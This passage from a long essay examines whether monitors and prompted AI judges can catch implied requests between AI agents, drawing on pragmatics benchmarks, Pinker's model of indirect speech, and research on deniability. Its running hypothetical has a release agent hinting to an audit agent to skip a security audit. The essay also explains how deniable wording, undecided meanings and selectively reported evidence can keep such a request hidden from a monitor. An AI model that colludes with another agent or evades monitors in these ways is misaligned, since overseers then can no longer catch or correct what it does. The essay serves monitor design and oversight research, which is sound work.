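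Training on the reasoning also helped with tasks the models had not practised. On a test of what words like "this" and "there" refer to, Gemma scored 16 before training, 4 after training on labels alone and 69 after training on reasoning. The trained models still misread sarcasm, however. The study also had no human baseline, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the indirect answers in more than half of the main test items.

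When the Gemma model trained by Sravanthi and colleagues answered wrongly, its reasoning was still correct in 29% of cases, according to a GPT-4o-mini grader that they checked against two linguists. In one example, the model reasoned that someone with "a number of things to do this weekend" probably had significant commitments, then answered that the person had no big plans. If a language model is used as a judge, a reviewer who reads only its reasoning could therefore approve a verdict that contradicts that reasoning.

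### Complaints, requests and literal readings

Yes-or-no answers don't capture the ambiguity of the audit remark, which could be a complaint or a request. Hota and Jokinen (2025) tested a closer case in *Implicature in Interaction*. They wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to chatbots and asked 51 people to sort them into indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance or action, and expressions of feeling. Under their definitions, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is a request for guidance, while "I feel so relieved today" expresses a feeling.

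GPT-4o chose the most common human label for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22 and GPT-3.5 for 10, which is the number expected from guessing. All three models are now old. On a typical message, about 72% of people chose the most common label, and on the most disputed one only 43% did, so GPT-4o probably agreed with the majority at least as often as the average participant. But Hota and Jokinen wrote the messages to fit their three groups, and messages between agents will not fit so neatly. When only 43% of people favour one reading, a judge that confidently picks it leaves out their disagreement, which is the most useful fact about the message.

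Small models also did well on a set of mental-health dialogues, although the human baseline was weak. For *PRIME* (Oram, Padole and colleagues, 2025), a psychiatrist and a psychologist labelled statements about the authors of Reddit posts as definitely true, definitely false or possibly true. For example, a post about feeling lonely and depressed might come with the statement that its author may have symptoms of depression. The best of twelve models agreed with the clinicians' labels 77% of the time, compared with 78% for two master's students in computer science. On the simpler task of deciding whether a reply agreed with a post, the best model and the students both scored 96%. On a third task, about what the author took for granted, the best model scored 71% and the students 68%.

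All twelve models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and matching two students with no clinical training doesn't show that a model can match clinicians. On the first task, the models did worst when the right answer was "might be true", which is often the answer a judge should give about a hint. Results also depended heavily on the form of the prompt. Qwen3-4B reached 77% with a few solved examples in the prompt but scored zero when asked to reason first, perhaps because the researchers had capped its output at 100 tokens (word fragments) and it ran out before giving an answer.

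Larger and newer models can also take a sentence too literally. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models in late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with 313 people on sentences containing "if" in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one type of test item, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and Paul does not mow it. Logically, he could still have received €50 for some other reason, but most people conclude that he did not.

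In the other type, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," and John is not hungry. Logic alone does not settle whether there is any pizza, but a listener can infer that there is, because John's appetite has no effect on what is in the oven. Linguists call this a biscuit conditional, and it is a convenient way to hint. An agent that writes "If you're short of time, the audit override is in the shared folder" has told the reader where the override is, whether or not the reader is short of time.

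People gave the expected answer about 88% of the time for the lawn sentences and 57% for the pizza sentences. Models did as well as people when the context stated the answer, but much worse when they had to infer it. Twelve models, including the three named above, mostly kept to the logical meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer for 11% of the lawn sentences and 3% of the pizza sentences. Another eight models treated every "if" as "only if". As a result, Llama 3.3 scored 97% on the lawn sentences and 17% on the pizza sentences. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the rest, and language made little difference.

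These scores slightly understate the models' ability. A careful reader could take a question like "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?" as a logic exercise and reply that Mary's words don't settle it. More than four in ten human answers also missed the expected reading of the pizza sentences. The scores still matter for anyone designing a prompted judge, because a question worded like a logic exercise may lead the judge to overlook a hint it could have recognised.

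### Harder tests for newer models

Two benchmarks from 2026 use five possible answers instead of two, and well-known models still trailed people on both. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes the situation around it. When a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest wants the window closed. In another situation, the same question could be an offer to turn on the heating. On 400 hard items, people averaged 88%. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o both scored 62%.

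The gap arises partly because Arai and Ren favoured items on which people had disagreed with a model. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. The kind of mistake matters more to a monitor than the exact score. Models often made too much of one negative detail and inferred hostility that people did not, which would produce false alarms in a monitor. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Prompts that asked for a charitable reading, a cautious one, or step-by-step reasoning about the speaker's intent helped the smallest models a great deal and the larger ones hardly at all.

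In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on real remarks from arguments and jokes on Chinese social media. The models wrote questions about what a comment meant in its thread, human annotators checked them, and each model then answered the questions that the other seven had written. There were 4,735 questions, each with five options. People scored 90.8% on a random sample of 300. The models averaged 68.7%, with GPT-5.5 at 63% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 60%. Both of these models came out in 2026, but their makers have since released stronger ones.

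The best score, 81%, came from Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that unexpectedly beat GPT-5.5. Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. GPT-5.5 answered 96% of Qwen's questions correctly but only 31% of Llama's. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a writer's questions may be hard because they draw sharper distinctions or because they are less well formed. The ranking may therefore reflect which writers' questions suited each model as much as how well the model understands implied meaning. On the 343 questions that the annotators had to repair, no model scored above 40%, but people scored only 64%, so some of those questions may have no clear answer.

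Hong and colleagues found some errors that were the opposite of those Arai and Ren describe. Models commonly turned uncomfortable remarks into pleasant ones, most visibly when disability, gender or class was involved. For example, a commenter sneered at a news story about a person with Down syndrome who had become a lawyer, treating it as political correctness gone too far. A DeepSeek model interpreted the comment as praise for the lawyer's achievement. A monitor that made the same errors would miss hostile messages. The two findings need not conflict, because the situations differ, but they mean that a designer cannot fix a judge simply by telling it to be more or less suspicious.

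Even when a model gets the direction of an inference right, it may get the strength wrong. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) compared three models with 371 people who judged a speaker who gave a figure either exactly or approximately. In one scenario, the speaker tells an insurance agent or a friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". People thought the exact speaker was more competent, especially when the listener needed an exact figure. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reproduced the direction of all ten such effects, but not their sizes. On average, GPT-4o mini's effects were off by 39% of the human effect, Claude's by 54% and Gemini's by 148%.

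Mühlenbernd then added parts of pragmatic theory to the prompt. Asking the models to consider what the speaker might know and want reduced the error to 31% for Claude and 85% for Gemini but barely changed it for GPT-4o mini. Asking them to consider what else the speaker could have said, the central step in RSA, increased the error for Claude and Gemini. Combining the two prompts reduced it for all three models. Errors of this size matter if a judge has to supply a likelihood ratio, because it could correctly treat the audit remark as evidence of a request but rate that evidence as twice as strong as it is.

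Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, found that when asked for explicit judgements, reasoning models predicted surprising details after a plain announcement such as "Mary is a surprising person", but not reliably when the only cue was the sentence structure or the conversational setting.

### Detecting manipulation

A monitor also has to decide whether an implied message is manipulative, which is harder to test. Several recent benchmarks measure whether models manipulate people rather than whether they can detect manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tested 13 models in 1,000 conversations and used an AI judge to score them. It acknowledges that assessing covert manipulation involves subjective interpretation. Because a benchmark like this relies on a prompted judge, it cannot also show that such judges are accurate.

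*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested only two models, GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B, on detecting manipulation. The models read 220 conversations from the competitive reality show *Survivor*, half of them manipulative, and had to name which of 11 techniques the speakers had used. When simply asked, GPT-4o was 27% accurate. Its precision, the share of its labels that were right, was 0.20, and its recall, the share of true labels that it found, was 0.31. Khanna and colleagues then had it list what each person did and said before inferring their attitudes. Accuracy rose to 42% and precision to 0.31, but recall fell to 0.20, so the model gave fewer wrong labels but missed more manipulation.

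These figures probably understate how well GPT-4o would detect whether any manipulation occurred, because naming the technique is harder. They also aren't false-positive rates, because precision depends on how many manipulative conversations the set contains. Khanna and colleagues may have made the task easier by using another language model to find conversations that might contain manipulation, which excluded any that this model overlooked.

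Human annotators often disagree about manipulation too. Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The five students who labelled the *Survivor* conversations had a kappa of 0.43. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to recognise, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. The 17 students who labelled *MentalManip* (2024), an earlier set of film dialogues, reached 0.60 on whether a dialogue was manipulative at all. The researchers had expected only moderate agreement because they considered the judgement very subjective.

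Specialists can label deception more consistently in some areas. In *DECOR* (2026), pairs of experts labeled deception in 600 scenarios generated by DeepSeek-R1. Their agreement on the model's replies (kappa) was 0.93 in economic scenarios but 0.55 in educational ones. Each scenario also included the model's reasoning, which a monitor that reads only messages would not have.

Training annotators can also increase agreement, but partly by excluding people who judge the dialogues differently. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) tested volunteers on 100 dialogues from an existing dataset and kept only the 12 who matched its labels at least 85% of the time. A model that scores well against these annotators' labels has learned their standard, which the monitor's users may not share.

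*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats detecting hidden influence and deciding whether it is wrong as separate questions. In its experiment, 1,035 people asked chatbots for practical advice, and some of the chatbots had hidden incentives that could be harmful or beneficial. A judge that could reliably detect a hidden incentive would still need some way to tell whether it was harmful or beneficial.

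### From benchmark scores to monitoring

None of these scores measures how often a prompted judge would be right about messages between agents. They may be too low in some respects, because some researchers deliberately collected items that models get wrong and many of the tested models are out of date. But most differences between the benchmarks and a monitor's work make the benchmarks easier.

Benchmark items usually have one agreed answer. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five people chose the same meaning, which excluded about a fifth of their items. Hong and colleagues removed questions that could have more than one answer. This makes sense for a test, because an answer can't be marked fairly when people disagree about what is correct. But a monitor can't discard ambiguous messages, and an agent that wanted to hide a request would have good reason to make it ambiguous.

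The speakers in most of these tests also want their listeners to understand them. Someone who says "I've gotta get up early" hopes the host will stop offering drinks, and a Wavelength player does better when the other player guesses correctly. The release agent, however, may word a message so that the audit agent understands it and the monitor does not. High scores on cooperative speech do not show that a judge could recover meaning that a sender is trying to hide from the monitor.

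Another problem is that Khanna and colleagues used equal numbers of manipulative and innocent conversations, and a judge's flags are less often correct when manipulation is rarer. Suppose a judge catches 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 20% of innocent ones. In a set with 100 of each, it raises 100 flags, and 80 of them are correct. If only one message in 1,000 is manipulative, the same judge reading 100,000 messages raises 80 correct flags and 19,980 false ones. Only about one flag in 250 is then correct, and few people would keep checking them.

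Researchers also select the context a model needs. Hong and colleagues reconstructed the post and earlier replies for each comment, and their models' average score fell from 68.7% to 29.6% without this context. A monitor may have thousands of messages to search, and the one that explains the audit remark could be weeks old or in a channel the monitor can't read.

Finally, the test question often reveals that there is an implied meaning to find. Arai and Ren asked which of five comments a speaker was most likely implying. The options included the literal reading, but they also included the right answer, so the model only had to recognise it. Hong and colleagues used only comments that annotators had identified as indirect or playful, so a model never had to decide whether a comment was meant literally. Most messages between agents are meant literally, and a monitor has to notice the exceptions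 without anyone pointing them out.

The wording of a question can influence a prompted judge, and the designer can't avoid this completely because the judge has to be asked something. Asking "Is the release agent trying to get the audit skipped?" suggests a reading of the remark that the judge might not have reached alone, and models that infer hostility from small details may accept the suggestion too easily. The designer can measure this effect by asking the same question about complaints the company knows are harmless, such as those agents sent after a release had already passed a full audit.

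## The case that deniable speech defeats monitors that read only content

Both methods described so far are ways to work out what a sender meant. The third view is that a monitor can succeed at this and still fail, because a careful sender picks wording that the monitor cannot act on. The argument comes from research on how people offer bribes, make threats and proposition each other. Grice treated conversation as cooperative, but *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) starts from the observation that most relationships mix cooperation with conflict. People whose interests matched perfectly could speak plainly in private, and people whose interests were entirely opposed would be openly hostile. Hints are useful between these extremes, when the speaker can't be sure whose side the hearer is on.

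### The driver and the officer

A police officer is about to ticket a driver for running a red light. The driver doesn't know whether this officer would take a bribe or arrest anyone who offered one. The driver can say nothing, offer money openly, or drop a hint such as "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here".

| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
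| Says nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offers a bribe openly | Goes free, pays the bribe | Arrest |
| Hints at a bribe | Goes free, pays the bribe | Ticket |

The hint looks like the best choice only because of the table's assumption that corrupt officers act on hints and honest ones don't. Pinker and colleagues built a small model to find out when hinting benefits the speaker.

Let q be the share of officers who are honest, and let c₀, c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the bribe, the ticket and an arrest. The driver chooses how direct to be. Directness is how far the possible readings of a message are limited to the fraught one, which here is the bribe. The more direct the remark, the higher the probability p that the officer treats it as a bribe and acts on it, by taking the money or making the arrest. If the officer does not act, the driver gets a ticket. The driver's expected cost is

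y = q[c₂p + c₁(1 − p)] + (1 − q)[c₀p + c₁(1 − p)]

Suppose first that both kinds of officer respond in the same way, with p rising in a straight line as the remark gets more direct. Collecting the terms gives

y = c₁ + p[q(c₂ − c₀) − (c₁ − c₀)]

The term in square brackets does not depend on what the driver says. If it is positive, any increase in p raises the expected cost, so the driver should keep quiet. If it is negative, the driver should make p as large as possible by asking outright. The expected cost of a hint always falls between the two, so a hint is never the best choice. The term changes sign when q equals (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀). With a bribe of 50, a ticket of 200 and an arrest that costs 5,000, that is 150/4,950, or about 3%. If more than 3% of officers are honest, the driver should say nothing. This result does not require the straight line, because the driver does best at one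 extreme or the other whenever both kinds of officer share the same p.

Now suppose that the officers understand the hint equally well but that the corrupt one acts on weaker evidence. In an example from Lee and Pinker, a corrupt officer takes the money once he is 80% sure that the driver is offering a bribe, while an honest officer needs to be 99% sure before making an arrest. A remark that leaves either officer 90% sure will buy off the corrupt one and get only a ticket from the honest one. If 80% of officers are honest, the expected costs are:

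- saying nothing: 200
- hinting: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170
- offering openly: 0.8 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 50 = 4,010

Pinker and colleagues show that a hint can be the best choice even when each officer's chance of acting rises gradually rather than at a sharp threshold, as long as the corrupt officer's rises sooner. The driver can also approach the subject in stages and watch how the officer reacts to each one, for example by apologising, then praising the police, then asking about a donation to a police charity.

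The honest officer waits for stronger evidence because some innocent drivers use the same wording as guilty ones, and a failed arrest could bring a claim for false arrest. According to Pinker and colleagues, the cost of an arrest therefore depends on how many guilty and innocent drivers use that wording. The likelihood ratio for the audit remark makes the same comparison.

In this example, hinting would lose its advantage if honest officers arrested just one hinting driver in 128, because a hint saves the driver only 30 compared with silence, whereas an arrest costs 4,800 more than a ticket. At these prices, hinting is cheaper than silence only if corrupt officers act on a hint more than 128 times as often as honest ones do. That ratio would fall to about five if half the officers were honest and an arrest cost 1,000.

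### From the officer to the monitor

Pinker and colleagues were writing about people, but their argument can extend to AI agents, with the monitor as the honest officer and a willing recipient as the corrupt one. If the release agent wants the audit skipped, it can hint to a willing audit agent, which loses little by acting on a hint it has misunderstood. A monitor that flags every complaint about audits will waste its reviewers' time and may stop legitimate releases. The release agent therefore needs a remark that is clear enough for the audit agent but too common among innocent senders for the monitor to flag.

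In the model, the honest officer understands the hint as well as the corrupt one does. If the monitor does too, a better theory of implicature or a more capable language model will not solve the problem. Either would help only by separating guilty senders from innocent ones who use the same words, for instance by detecting that the release agent never complains about audits that are sure to pass.

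The comparison is loose. The driver speaks to one officer of unknown type, whereas the release agent's message reaches two readers, and the agent may be certain that one of them is a monitor. *Assessing plausible deniability*, a page in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, describes a project that set out to model a closer case, in which a speaker weighs getting a message across to one person against being judged by a real or imagined bystander. The release agent may also face the driver's original problem, since an honest audit agent could report it.

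Two agents that have worked together for months might understand a hint that the monitor misses. That would make the sender safer than the driver, whose hint both kinds of officer understand.

The monitor also has an option that the officer in the model lacks. The officer must either make an arrest or write a ticket, but a monitor can hold the release until someone confirms that the audit ran. This milder response needs less evidence. If the monitor needs less evidence to act than the recipient does, any remark clear enough for the recipient is also clear enough for the monitor. However, this solution goes beyond content-based oversight.

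The driver also hints out of fear of arrest. An AI agent's training and instructions determine what it stands to lose when a monitor flags it. An agent that didn't care about being caught would have no strategic reason to hint, and a monitor could find its explicit requests in the text.

### Hints that fool nobody

People also hint when there is no law to break. Pinker and colleagues describe a restaurant critic whose magazine asked him to bribe his way to a table without a reservation. He didn't risk arrest, but he was very anxious about being refused and resorted to remarks like "I hope you can fit us in."

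They explain this with a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorts relationships into a few basic kinds. In one, a person has authority over another, in a second, people share freely, as families do, and in a third, they trade favours or goods on equal terms. A maître d' normally has authority over who sits where, and an open bribe treats that authority as something for sale. If the maître d' is offended, both people feel awkward, and the diner weighs that risk as the driver weighs the risk of arrest. A hint lets the maître d' refuse without either of them acknowledging the offer.

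AI agents may not have any such embarrassment to avoid, but they learned their wording from people who did, so they may hint out of habit even when they have nothing to hide.

Pinker and colleagues think that even hints nobody could misunderstand still differ from plain statements, because people regard plain language as leaving no room for doubt. When a hint is 99% clear, the remaining 1% gives both sides a reason to carry on as before. People also imagine how their words would sound to someone else. An eavesdropper or someone who hears a plain statement third-hand would understand it the same way, but the meaning of a hint depends on the tone and on what came before it.

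The last difference involves common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. When the boy in the story of the emperor's new clothes calls out that the emperor is naked, the crowd can already see it, but now everyone knows that everyone else has noticed, so they can no longer pretend. A hint avoids creating common knowledge. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both probably understand what he was offering. But she can still wonder whether he thinks she missed it, and he can wonder whether she thinks he missed her refusal, so they can go on as friends.

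The point about eavesdroppers applies directly to a monitored agent, because someone is actually reading its messages. Common knowledge affects what appears in the message log. If the release agent writes "skip the audit" and the audit agent agrees, the log contains an agreement. But if the release agent only complains and the audit agent quietly skips the audit, each can describe its own part as innocent, and a monitor searching the log for an agreement won't find one.

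### Experiments on hinting under threat

In the experiment by Lee and Pinker described earlier, participants chose hints much more often for riskier requests than for favours. Asked which wording was closest to what the speaker would say, 91% chose a hint for the sexual advance, 86% for the threat and 58% for the bribe, compared with between 21% and 34% for the various versions of the favour.

A second experiment tested the bribery model itself. Harvard undergraduates imagined driving through a fictitious former Soviet republic where police officers stopped them eight times. Each time they learned what share of local officers were honest and what a bribe, a ticket and an arrest would cost. They then divided 100 points among four wordings, from "I've really learned my lesson" to an open offer of fifty dollars. As the model predicts, they preferred vaguer wordings when more officers were honest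 and more direct ones when the ticket was relatively expensive.

They also thought that a corrupt officer was more likely to accept each of the three hints than an honest officer was to make an arrest over it. The model depends on this difference in thresholds, but the result shows only what students believed about imaginary officers. The sample was also small. Of the 51 students who signed up, 26 finished and 23 were included in the analysis.

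Participants were also vaguer than the model predicts. Even when no officers were honest, so an open offer carried no risk, they did not put all their points on it. Some of the hinting was therefore not a response to the stated penalties. In pilot tests, people had favoured the vaguest wording almost regardless of the numbers, so Lee and Pinker asked participants to imagine that they had met the officer off duty in a bar the night before. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the emotional discomfort of offending someone in authority.

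In a third experiment, 31 students judged how certain the characters would be of the speaker's intentions. All but one thought the officer would be 100% certain that an open offer was a bribe. For a thinly veiled offer, the median answer was 99%. Lee and Pinker see this as evidence that people put even the plainest hint in a different category from a statement. But the answer sheet may have encouraged the one-point gap, because it listed 99% ("virtually certain") and 100% ("absolutely certain") as separate options.

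The students also thought that certainty about a hint would fall as the question moved from what the officer knew to what the driver knew about the officer's knowledge, and so on. Certainty about the open offer stayed close to 100% throughout, which fits the account of common knowledge. Participants thought that a friend who later heard about a sexual advance would be more certain of its meaning than the woman who had received it, although Lee and Pinker had expected a hint to become less clear in the retelling. They don't regard this as a serious problem, because the friend was still not fully certain. The result is mildly encouraging for monitors, which are also third parties, because it suggests that an outsider need not be slower to recognise a hint.

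All of these participants were reasoning about fictional people. Juanchich, Sirota and Bonnefon ran six experiments on requests for charity that give a reason for caution about such methods. People judged indirect requests more polite than direct ones only when the donation was hypothetical. When it was real, their decision about whether to donate predicted how polite they found the request, and the wording did not.

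*What happens in vagueness* (Massenkoff, DeScioli and colleagues, 2025) describes an economic game in which a schemer and an accomplice could work together to take money from a third player, the mark. When a fourth player, the cop, was watching, the schemer was more likely to choose a vague message, "Some things are better left unsaid," which usually persuaded the accomplice to join in. In a second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages. These were also vaguer when the cop was watching, and they still recruited accomplices effectively.

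This is stronger evidence for the third view than the questionnaires, because the recipients acted on the messages. It also bears on whether a sender can be vague enough to worry an enforcer less without losing the accomplice. But a game about taking money gives players an obvious scheme to coordinate on, so even a very vague invitation may be enough, whereas an agent in a company would have to make clear which rule it wanted to break. "Some things are better left unsaid" would also stand out in a log of routine release messages, because innocent agents would have little reason to write it. The audit remark is harder for a monitor to catch because it is ordinary.

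### Politeness, habit and self-image

Some linguists think this research makes hinting look too calculated. Terkourafi (2011), in *The puzzle of indirect speech*, argues that even the examples used by Pinker and colleagues rely on a narrow kind of cooperation, because the hearer has to work out what the speaker means. Terkourafi also points to hints between people who have no need for deniability. Close friends and relatives may hint to emphasise how much they share, and other speakers hint to express who they are. On this account, hints usually come from several motives, which may conflict.

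Terkourafi gives the example of a mother who tells her grown daughter, "The baby is going to the other room." Replying in *Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation*, Pinker (2011) accepts that hinting has several functions and requires some cooperation, but disputes the example. He says the mother may simply be passing on news. If she is making a request, he thinks she avoids an order because her daughter is now an equal. He also insists that the use of hints needs explaining more than the use of plain speech, because hints are inefficient and easy to misunderstand.

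Terkourafi takes the objection further in *The importance of being indirect*, which disputes the common assumptions that every hint has a direct alternative and that every hint is strategic. Sometimes a speaker has a half-formed thought that no plain sentence would fully capture. The release agent might be in roughly that position if it can tell that the schedule is going wrong but has not worked out what should change. This is a problem for a speaker model that assumes the agent compares the hint with a direct request, because the agent may have no particular request in mind.

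Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *An Indecent Proposal*, proposed that people also hint for a private reason, to feel better about what they are doing. The researchers asked 160 people about four improper proposals, such as bribing a maître d', in direct and indirect wordings. Some participants imagined making the proposals themselves, and others imagined a stranger making them. Participants thought the indirect versions were easier to get away with, more morally acceptable and more likely to be used. Moral acceptability best predicted whether participants said they would make a proposal themselves, while ease of getting away with it best predicted whether they thought a stranger would.

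In a second study, people said they were more likely to do something wrong when the question described it gently, for example by calling cheating on a test "to check your answers". No one in these scenarios needed to hide the meaning from an enforcer. Participants were reporting how they would behave in imagined situations, and people like to think well of themselves, so the results may overstate the importance of conscience. But if speakers hint partly for their own comfort, some would still hint even if there were no penalty for asking openly.

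That complicates the earlier calculation for the audit remark, in which the likelihood ratio fell once the release agent could safely ask for a waiver. An agent that hints from habit would not switch so readily to asking, so its failure to ask for a waiver would be weaker evidence about its goal.

These criticisms weaken Pinker's explanation of why people hint, but they do not make a monitor's job easier. If people and agents often hint out of politeness, closeness or habit, more innocent messages will resemble guilty ones. Monaco observes in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* that a speaker can make a deniable remark without intending to use the deniability. So the fact that a message has an innocent reading is poor evidence that the sender planned to rely on it.

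### Why a denial works

It is strange that a denial can protect someone whose meaning was obvious. If Lee and Pinker's participants were right that the officer is 99% sure, why can't the officer act? *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability* (Peet, 2024) discusses a driver called Bassa who is stopped for speeding. Bassa mentions that he has plenty of cash and asks whether they could settle the matter right away. When the officer warns him that bribery is illegal, he says he only wanted to pay the fine.

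Peet identifies three claims that each seem true but can't all be true: Bassa has made it clear that he is offering a bribe; the officer is not in a position to hold him responsible for offering it; and if someone has clearly done something, others can normally hold that person responsible for it.

Peet's solution is that "clear" can mean either very likely or known, a distinction he illustrates with a well-known problem about evidence. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten bought tickets. Mickaël was there, and we know nothing else about how he got in. There is a 99% chance that he didn't pay, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. He could easily be one of the ten. Likewise, a few drivers are naive enough to think they can pay a fine at the roadside, and the officer has no evidence that Bassa isn't one of them. She can be very confident that he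 was offering a bribe, but she doesn't know it, and Peet argues that blaming him requires knowledge.

The officer may still act on her confidence in other ways. Peet says that she can warn Bassa about the law, just as someone with strong statistical evidence that a neighbour is a killer can refuse to let the neighbour babysit. This limits the third view, because a monitor that flags a message for review is not convicting anybody. If Peet is right, deniability protects the release agent from blame but does not stop a company from holding the release or running the audit again. Whether it is practical to do this for every suspicious complaint depends on how many are false alarms.

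Deniability also depends on what the hearer knows. Peet notes that if the officer knew that Bassa understood how to pay traffic fines, Bassa could not plausibly deny his meaning. A company could apply this by telling its agents to send complaints about audits to a particular person. If an agent then complained to the audit agent instead, an innocent explanation would be much less plausible, because compliant agents would rarely do so.

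Asking the release agent what it meant may not help much. Peet argues that the officer already expects Bassa to deny offering a bribe, since he would do so whether or not he was guilty. His denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and tells her nothing new. Peet makes this point against a rival account, on which the hearer at first knows what the speaker meant and loses that knowledge when the speaker denies it. A denial could be informative if the speaker delivered it badly, like the nervous man in Peet's example who stammers through his explanation. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, adds that a denial prompts hearers to reconstruct the context of the remark, and some reconstructions are more believable than others. A monitor could, for example, check the release agent's explanation against the release schedule.

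Other denials work even though nobody believes them. In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, Berstler points out that most writers, including Pinker and Lee, think deniability depends on what the audience believes or knows. Berstler thinks it can also come from social practices that let people pretend. The MIT News article *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (2026) gives the example of Brad, an employee whose disclosure reached a competitor. At a meeting, a colleague looks straight at him and says she knows nobody there would dream of leaking information. Everyone who knows the story understands the accusation, but she can deny making it.

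Power can have a similar effect. Peet describes an executive who makes a lewd remark to an intern. The intern knows exactly what he meant, but she can't challenge his denial without suffering for it. Peet calls this implausible deniability, because the consequences of speaking up stop her, rather than a lack of evidence.

These two kinds of protection should matter less for AI agents. People often don't challenge a colleague's transparent denial because they have to keep working together, but a company doesn't have to extend that courtesy to its software. It can adopt a rule that treats a sufficiently obvious hint as a request. The rule wouldn't address Bassa's kind of deniability, where the innocent reading might be true.

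### When the speaker has not decided

Everyone cited so far has assumed that the speaker means something in particular, even if others can't prove it. D'Ambrosio (2025), in *Manipulative underspecification*, describes speakers who deliberately leave their meaning open and choose it later, depending on how the audience responds. He calls this pied piping. Because the speaker can plausibly claim or deny any of the available interpretations, they can later try to change what the conversation has established. D'Ambrosio is mainly interested in people who do this to avoid conflict, create an appearance of agreement or gain status.

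An agent could fish for a favour in the same way. If the audit agent answers the release agent's remark with "I could skip it this once," the release agent can say, "That would help," as if it had been asking for that. If the audit agent replies that audits are compulsory, the release agent can say that it was only complaining. The release agent may not have settled on either meaning when it sent the remark.

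This is a problem for both methods of inferring intentions. A model that compares "wants the audit skipped" with "is complaining" assumes that one of these was true when the agent wrote the message. If a prompted judge is asked which one the agent meant, the question may have no answer. Someone could add a third type of speaker to the model, one that would accept a skipped audit but won't ask for it. But the remark itself would do little to distinguish this speaker from an ordinary complainer, since both might write the same thing.

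The next few messages could show whether the release agent wanted the audit skipped. If the audit agent offers to skip it and the release agent accepts, the acceptance is much better evidence than the original remark, and a monitor should judge the exchange as a whole. But the audit agent could skip the audit without replying, which would leave the monitor with no more text to read.

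## Whether the inference survives a speaker who does not cooperate

In Grice's account, a hearer works out an implicature by assuming the speaker is cooperating, and in a basic RSA model the speaker wants the listener to believe the truth. A manipulator may want the listener to believe something false, and a monitor that assumes a helpful speaker will then interpret the manipulator's words as the manipulator hopes.

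*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) gives a courtroom example. A lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she falsified an incident report, and she replies that a colleague once corrected one. A hearer who trusts her will take this as a truthful denial, while one who remembers what she stands to lose can recognise the denial without relying on it. Hearers can still use Grice's reasoning to work out what she wants to convey, but it gives them no grounds for believing her.

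The release agent might be uncooperative in either of two ways, depending on whether the audit agent is willing to skip the audit. If it is willing, the release agent wants it to understand the hint and hides its meaning only from the monitor. If it is unwilling, the release agent has to persuade it, perhaps with misleading reasons, and the monitor has to judge those reasons as well as recognise the request.

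### A speaker with an agenda

RSA does not strictly need an honest speaker. The listener inverts whatever model of the speaker they have, so the model can include a motive to persuade. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the speaker this utility:

U(u; w, w\*) = log L₀(w | u) + β × log L₀(w\* | u)

The first term comes from basic RSA and rewards the speaker for leading a literal listener to the true state, w. The second rewards the speaker for leading that listener to w\*, the state the speaker wants the listener to believe, whether or not it is true. The bias parameter β sets how much persuasion matters, and when β is 0 the speaker only informs.

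As in basic RSA, the speaker chooses an utterance by the softmax rule, and a listener who knows the speaker's goal and bias reasons backward from that choice. The first term still rules out false utterances, so this speaker picks true statements that help its case.

A weak argument can therefore count against the claim it supports. Suppose the release agent wants the audit agent to believe that a release is safe, and the prior probability that it is safe is 50%. Passing the basic tests is weak evidence of safety, because 95% of safe releases and 80% of unsafe ones pass them. Passing a full security scan is strong evidence, because 80% of safe releases pass it and only 10% of unsafe ones do. The release agent mentions only that the release passed the basic tests.

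Taken at face value, the message that the release passed the tests raises the chance that it is safe to 54%. But an agent eager to make its case would have mentioned the scan if the release had passed it, so its silence implies that the release failed. If the two results are independent once we know whether a release is safe, 19% of safe releases pass the tests and fail the scan, compared with 72% of unsafe ones, so the chance that this release is safe falls to 21%.

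### The Stick Contest

Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. To test whether it depends on what people expect of the speaker, Barnett and colleagues devised a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but the judge can't. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick.

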